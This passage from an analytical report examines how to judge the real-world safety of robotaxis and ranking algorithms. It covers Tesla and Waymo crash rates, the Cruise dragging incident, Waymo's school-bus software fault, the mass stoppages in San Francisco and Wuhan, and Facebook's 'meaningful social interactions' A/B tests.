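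Tesla's rate is 17.5 crashes per million miles, five times the 3.48 that Teoh and colleagues calculated for human drivers in Austin. But this compares all of Tesla's crashes with only the police-reported human ones, the same mismatch that made Waymo look twice as dangerous as people. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to report to police, the average that Teoh and colleagues found across companies, Tesla would have three such crashes, or 3.8 per million miles, about the same rate as human drivers.

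For most of a year, Tesla redacted the written account in every crash report as confidential business information, so outsiders could not check what had happened. No other operator did this. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduces the accounts of all 17 crashes up to March 2026, which Tesla released that spring. In seven, another road user hit a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward. In eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a chain, a kerb or an electricity pole, at no more than 18 miles per hour. One of the other two involved a car reversing the wrong way in a parking lot, and the other involved a dog, which ran off.

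In two of the crashes, a remote operator took over a stuck car and drove it into a fence or a barricade. A safety monitor was also in the car every time. A monitor can prevent crashes that the software would have had alone, so the early record may well make the software look safer than it was.

Tesla began offering some rides without monitors in January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, an analyst's blog post (Motorhead, 2026), counts 24 crashes of these driverless cars in nearly two million miles up to September, or about 12 per million. These are again unfiltered reports, so they don't establish the title's claim. One such report, quoted in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, counts as a crash with hospitalisation because a passenger reported seeking medical care after the car drove over a pothole in Dallas.

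Tesla's driverless cars are better compared with Waymo's unfiltered rate of 7.4 per million. Tesla's rate appears about 60% higher, even though most of Waymo's reports date from years when even minor damage had to be reported. The cities and dates differ, so the gap is a reason for concern but not a reliable measure of relative safety. Remote driving sets Tesla apart more than its crash total does. Motorhead finds five crashes with a remote operator controlling a Tesla, and none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox.

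Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. It entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026) and had eight reported crashes in about two months (Loynds, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, 2026). We cannot calculate a crash rate from that number without the Cybercab's mileage.

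A poor benchmark can also make a system look much safer than it is. Tesla executives have claimed that a car using Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance system in its private cars, is ten times safer than one driven by a person. In a letter to NHTSA, two US senators described how Tesla arrived at such figures (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with human crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a broader group that includes many milder crashes. It also compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older. Finally, it attributed a crash to the system only if the system had been on within five seconds of the impact, so it would exclude a crash in which the driver took over six seconds before impact. The federal order uses a 30-second window.

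### Harm without a crash

Even a perfect comparison of crash rates omits any harm that doesn't involve a collision. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incident reports and no crashes, so the alleged speeding adds nothing to Tesla's crash rate, just as the school-bus violations add nothing to Waymo's.

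Crash data also omit blocked streets, including those that Waymo's cars blocked during a power cut in San Francisco. If a stationary robotaxi delays a fire engine for three minutes, the people harmed are in a burning building some distance away, and they won't appear in any crash report. The senators' letter cites officials who said that five Waymos blocked first responders during a shooting. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that in July 2026 the US Department of Transportation urged developers to fix the problem and called a vehicle that cannot safely interact with emergency crews "a danger to the general public".

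The senators want NHTSA to collect reports of such incidents, along with every company's mileage. These data would show how often robotaxis obstruct emergency crews and whether the rate is falling. Comparing that rate with human drivers' would also require a count of how often human drivers obstruct crews, which police crash records do not contain.

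## Investigating single failures: the Cruise crash and Waymo's school buses

Cruise's robotaxis drove more than five million miles before one of them injured a pedestrian, in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human driver had knocked the woman into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise did not mention the dragging when it first briefed regulators. Three weeks later, California suspended the company's permit to run driverless cars.

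Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told officials about the crash. Cruise also hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators.

### What the Cruise car did

The robotaxi and a Nissan had set off side by side from a red light. The woman walked across the robotaxi's lane against a "Do Not Walk" signal and paused in the next lane, in front of the Nissan. The times in the table come from Exponent's analysis and are counted from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

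| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.8 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +0.2 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves off again |
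| +3.8 | Its traction control comes on because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| +5.8 | The software registers a malfunction and orders an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest |

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit the woman even if its software had responded as soon as the Nissan hit her. Human drivers take about two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and she landed in the lane less than a second before the impact. But Exponent also found a weakness in the software's planning. The software predicted where the Nissan and the woman would go and checked whether either would cross the robotaxi's path, but it did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her and throw her into that path.

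The second movement had a different cause. After any impact, Cruise's software estimated which part of the car had been involved, using the positions of nearby objects just beforehand. The car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, could by then detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the car. A frontal collision with a person should have led to an emergency stop. The software treated a side collision as less severe and ordered the car to pull over in the outermost lane, away from traffic.

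The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move. But Cruise's digital map mislabeled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but never identified them as part of a person. It eventually stopped the car because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others.

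Exponent found no broken hardware or malfunctioning software that could have contributed. Pulling over is a sensible response to a scrape along the side, but the car did so because its software had misjudged the woman's position and mislabelled the lane. A human driver would probably have hit her too, but Exponent judged that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

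Few engineers would have thought to stage this whole sequence in a closed test, but a simpler test might have exposed the danger. Testers could have put a dummy under the front of a stationary car and watched whether the car moved off, without having to guess how a person might end up there.

### What Cruise told its regulators

Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, whose driver had fled. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that proved the reports wrong, but it ended before the robotaxi dragged the woman. Executives concentrated on correcting the story and showed journalists a slowed-down version that stopped just before the robotaxi hit her.

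Evidence of the dragging reached Cruise's computers the same night. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood along the car's path, and the pictures were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. A 45-second recording, which showed the dragging in one of its nine camera views, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification about it until 6:28 a.m.

Before Cruise met officials later that day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who gave the briefings. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's staff intended to play the full recording and expected officials to ask about it. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the recording properly, and the staff did not describe the dragging aloud.

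Cruise employees said they showed the recording without trouble to other officials, in the city's police, fire and transport departments, and discussed the dragging with them. NHTSA received a copy within hours. But the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's driverless permit, said that Cruise had shown it only part of the crash and that it learned of the dragging from another agency.

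Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive them. That conclusion deserves caution because the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, it did not interview the regulators, and a forensic search could not establish which video the DMV had seen. On the night of the crash, a Cruise vice president had asked for a version of the video showing "the person landing in front of us and then cut it there", although staff probably never played it to regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had given NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging.

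The DMV suspended the permit on 24 October 2023. Cruise soon halted its driverless rides in other states and never resumed them, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The car's cameras had recorded the best evidence of what went wrong, and the DMV depended on Cruise to show it. Any outside evaluation of a live system has the same weakness if only the operator holds the recordings.

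### How an update sent Waymo's cars past school buses

In Austin, the school district had its own recordings because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One Waymo car passed a bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road, the district wrote in a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

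In its recall filing to NHTSA, Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The existing rule then made the car drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

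This kind of regression is hard to catch because it comes from the combination of the new predictions and the old rule. An engineer could check each separately and find nothing wrong. To catch it, a test would have to put a car running both in front of a stopped school bus, in conditions that made the new predictions go wrong.

A gradual release did not reveal the problem in time either. Waymo deployed the software broadly in mid-September, about four weeks after the release date. The first event it later linked to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. The cars that received the release early may have encountered too few stopped school buses to reveal the fault.

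Waymo's own monitoring detected the 22 September event, for which police issued no citation. In October, its engineers found out why its cars were passing school buses more often. By then NHTSA had opened its own investigation, after a Waymo car drove around a school bus in Atlanta. On 30 October a Waymo safety committee ordered a correction outside the normal release schedule, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

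The cars stayed in service for the eight weeks between the first known event and the last installation. On 2 December, Waymo's safety board decided to file a recall after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses. The company reported 12 citations linked to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and no collisions.

Waymo wrote that its engineers had been analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses. This implies that its cars had sometimes passed them before the August release, for other reasons. The correction removed one cause and included some other improvements, but Waymo did not say it had removed every cause.

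### Violations after the correction

On 5 November Waymo told the school district that software updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied by letter on 20 November that there had been five more violations since then, out of 19 so far that school year. The lawyer demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Some of those five violations may have involved cars without the updates, since Waymo had only begun installing them on 5 November.

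Four days after the letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office, Tanya Topka, sent Waymo an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). She asked whether the company had stopped driving at those times or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo kept its cars running and filed the recall.

Delays in installation cannot explain the later violations. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a parking lot for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. He described the session as a further test of the software, while Waymo described it as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions", in a statement reproduced in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing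 school buses*. Four hours in a parking lot could not reproduce everything that happens at a bus stop on a busy road.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus but drove on after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. Changing the rule about priority vehicles could not prevent violations like this one. Hafezizadeh described another pattern, in which some Waymo cars did not stop for the bus at all.

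The NTSB is still investigating the 12 January case and similar ones, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. It intends to determine the probable cause and recommend ways to prevent further incidents. Its preliminary report establishes what happened on 12 January, but not why the assistant answered "No".

Waymo also told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since its update, but the district's figures are too small to confirm this. The district recorded 19 violations in about 13 weeks of school up to 20 November, then five more by mid-January, in roughly five weeks of school excluding holidays. At the earlier rate, there would have been about seven. Chance could easily explain a difference of two, and the amount of driving near school buses may also have changed.

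### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 of Waymo's cars. The agency will assess whether the recall was an adequate remedy and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) explains that a query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but is not a finding that the remedy failed.

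NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the correction. Incidents could still have become less frequent after the correction, because the period after it was much longer. Only about two months passed between the broad release of the faulty software and the end of the correction, whereas almost a year passed between the correction and the query.

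Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. If this is right, it is much better evidence than the December and January figures. The Austin district was recording about one violation per school week that winter, and roughly 20 school weeks passed between March and the query, so having no violations would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

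But an absence of citations is weaker evidence than an absence of violations, because a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and police act on it. The event that Waymo's own monitoring found on 22 September led to no citation. Waymo's reply also defends the November correction less well than it may seem to. If nearly all the later incidents happened before March, they were concentrated in the months just after the correction, which would suggest that a later change solved the problem.

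The published counts cannot settle this, because they cover different things.

| Count | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the August fault, up to 14 November 2025 | NHTSA |
| 19 | Violations that the Austin district had recorded by its November 2025 letter | Michigan Public |
| 24 | Violations that the Austin district had recorded by mid-January 2026 | School Transportation News |
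| 6 | Violations that Atlanta's public schools recorded | Claims Journal |
| 8 | Citations from the Austin district that NHTSA listed when it opened the query | Bot Mutiny |

NHTSA has the total number of incidents but marked it confidential. Monthly counts of the incidents and of the stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered would show whether the November correction worked.

Waymo has since had to correct another fault in which its cars set off too early. In November 2026 it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because some did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The resemblance gives investigators a reason to look for a common cause, though it does not establish one.

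### What crash statistics would have recorded

In a crash rate, the Cruise crash would count as one injury to a pedestrian, and it would have counted the same if the robotaxi had stopped at once and stayed there. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers on the streets Waymo's taxis use would have been in one or two crashes that injured a pedestrian over five million miles, so Cruise's record would have looked normal. Investigators had to reconstruct the crash to distinguish the first impact, which was hard to avoid, from the robotaxi's second movement, which a human driver would probably not have made.

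Finding the cause of a failure also helps engineers identify which other cars could fail the same way. One person driving past a school bus is little evidence about other drivers, but Waymo's August fault was in shared software, so engineers who understood it in one car knew that the other cars with that release had it too. They could correct it before it caused a collision, without waiting for a pattern in crash data.

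Exponent could explain the crash sequence in hundredths of a second, but a reconstruction cannot show how common a failure is. With one pedestrian injury in five million miles, the standard 95% interval for Cruise's true rate runs from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. The dragging could have been a freak event or one that a growing fleet would have repeated within months.

Investigators also don't see a representative sample of failures, because they tend to hear about those that injure someone or happen in front of a camera. NHTSA's school-bus investigation followed a video from Atlanta, and most of the cases that outsiders documented came from Austin, where every bus has cameras. The Los Angeles school district had no documented violations by Waymo, according to Education Week (2026), which is reassuring only if someone there would have noticed violations.

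Austin's cameras allow a rough comparison with human drivers. They record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all of them by people. Waymo had 24 violations by mid-January, about halfway through the school year, or roughly 0.7% of the total for that period. If its cars made up less than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus, they did worse than the average driver. That seems more likely than not, because a robotaxi fleet is a small part of a city's traffic, but nobody has published the share. Waymo's driving logs should show how many stopped school buses its cars met.

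## When a whole fleet stops at once: San Francisco and Wuhan

All of Waymo's cars had the school-bus fault, but one car and one bus were enough to reveal it. Other fleet-wide failures happen only when many cars are on the road at once, and can happen even when each car does what its designers intended. Waymo's cars failed this way in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan, probably because they had lost contact with the company's servers.

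### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits at the junction until the assistant answers.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars crossed dark junctions without notable trouble. From about 5 pm, requests for confirmation far exceeded the usual number, and the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and resumed them the next day in most areas.

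Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the commission's rules class as needing outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams.

Waymo also said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. That is good evidence that the software could handle a dark signal, but the failure arose because too many cars requested confirmation at the same time.

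### Why the waits grew

Such a queue can form quickly. In an invented example, a company has 800 cars and 20 remote assistants, who can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On a normal day each car asks for help once every 40 minutes, which makes 20 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. In a blackout each car asks once every 16 minutes, which makes 50 requests a minute, 10 more than the assistants can answer.

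The assistants now fall behind by ten requests every minute. If *a* requests arrive per minute and the staff can answer *s*, then after *t* minutes a new request has to wait

wait = *t* × (*a* − *s*) / *s*

After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes 7.5 minutes to reach an assistant. The wait keeps growing as long as requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them. At 39 requests a minute, the same staff would have kept up.

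The backlog would be somewhat less severe in a real fleet, because a waiting car doesn't make new requests. In the example, the queue would level off once about 160 cars were stopped, each for about four minutes. That would still leave a fifth of the fleet stopped in the road at any moment.

If the company had tried the same software in 80 cars with the same 20 assistants, the blackout would have produced five requests a minute and no queue. With only two assistants, the 80 cars would have had the same trouble as the full fleet. The danger therefore depends more on the number of cars per assistant than on the size of the fleet, and a company can reach the limit by adding cars faster than staff. Waymo said its confirmation process dated from its early deployment and was now being adapted to its current scale.

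### The city's account

San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) published a summary, which differs from Waymo's filing mainly in its account of the effects on emergency services.

| | Waymo's filing | The city's account |
|---|---|---|
| Stoppages | 1,593 stops, with 829 cars in the area | "Over 1500" stalled robotaxis |
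| Manual retrievals | Under 4% of stops | At least 63 |
| Cars that first responders moved | Two | At least two |
| Emergency services delayed | No figure | An ambulance, by 40 minutes, and crews going to two fires |

The city almost certainly confused stops with cars in its first figure, since a car could stop more than once. The retrieval figures are consistent, because 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. The two sides' accounts of the effect on emergency services differ because they kept different records. Waymo counted how often its cars stood still, which does not show whether an ambulance was waiting behind them. Fire crews knew when a car had blocked them but could not see the rest of the fleet. One of the two fires was the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

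Waymo also counted a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. The 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours, and the total could be several times higher. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no durations in its filing, and at the hearing it declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. It also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, which an outsider would need to repeat the queue calculation with real numbers.

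On 9 January a Waymo representative refused to give state regulators the number of stops or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily published the number, but it still claims confidentiality for the same data in its quarterly reports. Without a figure for an ordinary day, nobody outside the company and the commission can work out how many of the 1,593 stops the blackout caused.

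Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline that police and firefighters use to reach the company. City officials said one response took almost an hour. The delays made it harder for first responders to get cars moved just when the most cars were in the way.

### Fewer questions for remote staff

Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals surge. On 20 December, such an alert could have let Waymo act less than an hour sooner, because the surge began at about 5 pm and the company suspended rides at about 5:55 pm. Waymo can also flag a regional blackout to the cars in that area. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) reports that a Waymo manager told the hearing these cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

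This reduces the number of requests instead of adding staff, and it should work well in another blackout. But it also removes a human check when the streets are unusually disorderly. How much that matters depends on how often the assistants had been preventing mistakes. Waymo says it cannot always tell whether a stopped car needed the help it received. The check can also cause errors, as it did when the assistant in Austin gave the wrong answer about a school bus.

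Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former NHTSA adviser, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal. Backup staff would help with any surge, even an unexpected one, whereas the blackout setting helps only in blackouts. But they would cost money even when nothing went wrong, and they couldn't help a car that had lost its data link.

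### The Wuhan outage

Wuhan police began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads at 8:57 pm on 31 March, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). GDN Online reported that a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more. Baidu does not publish the size of its fleet, so outsiders cannot tell what share of it stopped. Police reported no injuries, although videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending some stationary cars.

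One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road when his car stopped. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). After about half an hour, a recorded message gave the cause as a "network issue".

Some passengers got help much more easily than others. One reached customer service through the emergency button within seconds. Another had to call the hotline more than 20 times because the system kept ending the call, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix. A hundred stranded cars can overload a hotline even if each passenger calls only once, and passengers who cannot get through will call again.

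Police gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, thought a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at once. Lu's experience gives this some support, since his car left the main carriageway once the emergency system responded and so could apparently still drive.

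凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a commentary on the same site, states as fact that the cars lost their link to the cloud and carried out a "minimum risk" manoeuvre. A robotaxi does this when it cannot safely continue, and in Wuhan it meant stopping on the spot. Stopping is often reasonable for one car on a quiet street, but dozens of cars stopping on a ring road create a danger that the manoeuvre was supposed to prevent.

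Neither Baidu nor the authorities have confirmed this explanation. On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau promised to publish the investigation's findings. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that five months later Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. Coverage of its Wuhan service in late November gives no official cause either. San Francisco's account of its blackout has gaps, but outsiders can at least follow how the failure developed.

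### China pauses new permits

On 14 April three Chinese ministries ordered local authorities across the country to review the safety of their robotaxi trials, according to Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). The government also stopped issuing new permits, according to unnamed sources in The Edge Singapore's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, so companies could not add cars, start new trials or enter new cities. Baidu had to suspend its service in Wuhan, but its competitors Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

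The pause in permits limited how many more cars could fail together while officials looked for similar weaknesses elsewhere. It did not address the risk from cars already on the road, which could have depended on a data link in the same way. The review ended in late June, and some cities then began issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen.

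A draft national standard, completed on 16 June, would address the suspected cause by requiring a driving system to handle the situation by itself when communications are unstable or remote help fails.

Wuhan residents saw Apollo Go cars on the streets again in July, some with safety drivers. In August passengers could book rides in three outer districts, but users in one reported long waits with no car available. In mid-November local officials still described road tests in one zone as preparation for a phased return of the commercial service, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

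Apollo Go had driven more than 390 million kilometres in total by the end of October. But as with power cuts, the relevant measure of exposure is the number of lost connections, which Baidu would have to publish separately.

### Could a closed test have found these failures?

Waymo could have found the San Francisco problem in simulation. It knew how many cars and assistants it had, and it could have estimated how often the cars would request help in a simulated city of dark signals. That estimate might have been wrong, since human drivers behave unpredictably at dark junctions. But engineers could have raised the rate of requests until the assistants fell behind, then considered whether a large blackout could plausibly produce that rate. Repeated tests of one car at one dark signal would have missed the problem.

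Whether testing could have revealed the Wuhan failure in advance depends on its cause. If the cars did stop because they lost their connection, engineers could have learned how a car reacts by disconnecting one on a test track. They could then easily have predicted what would happen if a hundred lost their connection, since the cars ran similar software. If the cause was an obscure fault in Baidu's servers, a closed test might not have triggered it, but a disconnection test would still have shown what the cars do afterwards. Live use had also provided a warning in July 2024, when several Apollo Go cars stopped on Wuhan's streets and held up traffic, according to FintecDaily.

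A stress test would combine several of these problems. The company could replay a normal day's requests to its real remote staff at two, five and ten times the usual speed and record when waits begin to grow. It could then repeat the test with half the staff while firefighters call the hotline to ask for a car to be moved. On a closed road, it could cut the data link to a group of cars and see whether they clear the lane or block one another. Retrieval crews should take part too, because they may have to drive through the same traffic jam.

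Such a test needs a pass mark set in advance, such as the longest time a car may block a lane. Companies may resist fixed limits. In its filing, Waymo opposed a required response time even for passenger support, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and the cars learn to solve more problems alone. That is a fair objection to prescribing the number of staff, but a weaker one to limiting waiting times, since a company could meet the limit with more staff or with cars that need less help.

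Koopman told Insurance Journal that if a company handles a blackout badly, regulators should require proof that it can handle an earthquake. He called the December failure "just a shot across the bow". Literal proof is too much to require, since no test can reproduce an earthquake. But Waymo's remedy could fail in one, because the company has to send the blackout message to its cars, and an earthquake could cut power and the mobile network together. Cars that never received the message might still stop to ask for help, and their requests wouldn't get through.

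Koopman and Cummings both propose extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. A size threshold is easy to check and would have applied to Waymo well before the blackout, but it is a rough substitute for the number of cars per remote assistant, which regulators could ask for directly.

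## Companies' own live experiments: A/B tests, holdouts and staged releases

An online platform can give two versions of its product to comparable groups of people at the same time, which a robotaxi company can hardly do. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users typically run at least 10,000 such experiments a year, and some run over 100,000, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop with experts from 15 platforms. Because users are assigned to versions at random, these experiments should provide much better evidence than crash statistics. Yet Facebook in 2018 and OpenAI in 2025 each released a change after encouraging tests on real users, and their own staff came to see it as harmful.

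### How a ranking change reaches users

A feed algorithm predicts how likely a user is to click on, like or comment on each available post. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results:

score = *w*₁ × P(click) + *w*₂ × P(like) + *w*₃ × P(comment) + …

Posts with the highest scores go to the top. A real formula may have hundreds of further terms, such as penalties for clickbait.

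Suppose an engineer wants to raise the weight on comments in a feed's ranking formula. She first runs the new formula on stored data to see which posts would move up. This offline scoring is a closed test, and it reveals little about how people would react to the new order, because the stored clicks come from people who saw the old one. She then runs an A/B test on perhaps 1% of users. After a week or two, her colleagues compare a few metrics and decide whether to launch. If they approve, the company extends the change in stages, sometimes keeping a small holdout group on the old version.

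Different metrics matter at each level, as Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, explain.

| Level | What the metric is for | Usual period | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking formula | Choosing which post comes first | Each time the feed loads | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |
| Launch decision | Approving or rejecting one change | 1–2 weeks | Clicks, posts viewed, quality |
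| Holdout | Judging a team's work as a whole | 6–12 months | Posts viewed, daily users, quality |
| Company goal | Judging the business | A quarter or a year | Daily users, revenue, views of posts that break the rules |

Most of these are proxy metrics, easily measured quantities that a company uses in place of what matters. For example, a company may use clicks this week as a proxy for the number of users next year, which is itself a poor measure of whether people are better off.

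Two weeks is also a short time for measuring a ranking change. Participants at a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues estimated that such a change on social media takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, the share visible after *t* days is 1 − 2^(−*t*/30), or 15% after a week and 28% after two.

The direction of an effect seldom reverses over time, but changes to content quality are an exception. Facebook removed some of its quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After one month, these users viewed about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the holdout group's after three months. A launch team that looked only at the first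 result would have made the wrong choice in both cases, even by its company's own commercial standards.

A holdout group that receives no changes can also reveal harm that accumulates over many launches. If each of 200 changes lowers user satisfaction by 0.05%, an ordinary A/B test is unlikely to detect any one of them, but together they lower it by almost 10%.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

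In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. The company responded with a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), and reorganised its News Feed to increase it. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which draws on internal notes disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, describes how staff chose the metric's weights in little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post as a result.

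Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a substantial comment. It multiplied the total by 0.5 if the people involved belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

Facebook's formula counted a long enough insult as a meaningful interaction. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them attacks on BuzzFeed or arguments about race. If all the comments were substantial, they earned 480,000 points, or 144,000 if every commenter was a stranger. A family photo with 50 likes and ten comments from close friends would earn 350.

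Facebook tested three strengths of the new ranking on some of its users before launching it in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Tests that August confirmed this, but also showed that comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. The change had succeeded by the usual launch criteria, and an internal note from November 2019 called it "beneficial for most metrics".

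Other evidence was less favourable. In surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. That November, a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true for 13 other publishers. Political parties in several European countries complained to Facebook that they now had to attack their opponents to reach anyone. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had raised the negative share of the party's posts from half to 80%. These complaints fit Facebook's findings on clicks, though parties may like to blame an algorithm for their own choices.

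The tests before launch could hardly have shown this response. A publisher gains almost nothing by rewriting its posts for the 1% of readers in an A/B test, so everyone in the test was reading posts written for the old algorithm. Provoking arguments became worthwhile only after Facebook changed the feed for everybody. A longer test, or one with more randomly chosen users, would have had much the same problem. Facebook could have launched the change in a few whole countries first and watched what publishers there did, though comparing a handful of countries is much less precise than comparing millions of users.

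### Removing the weight on anger

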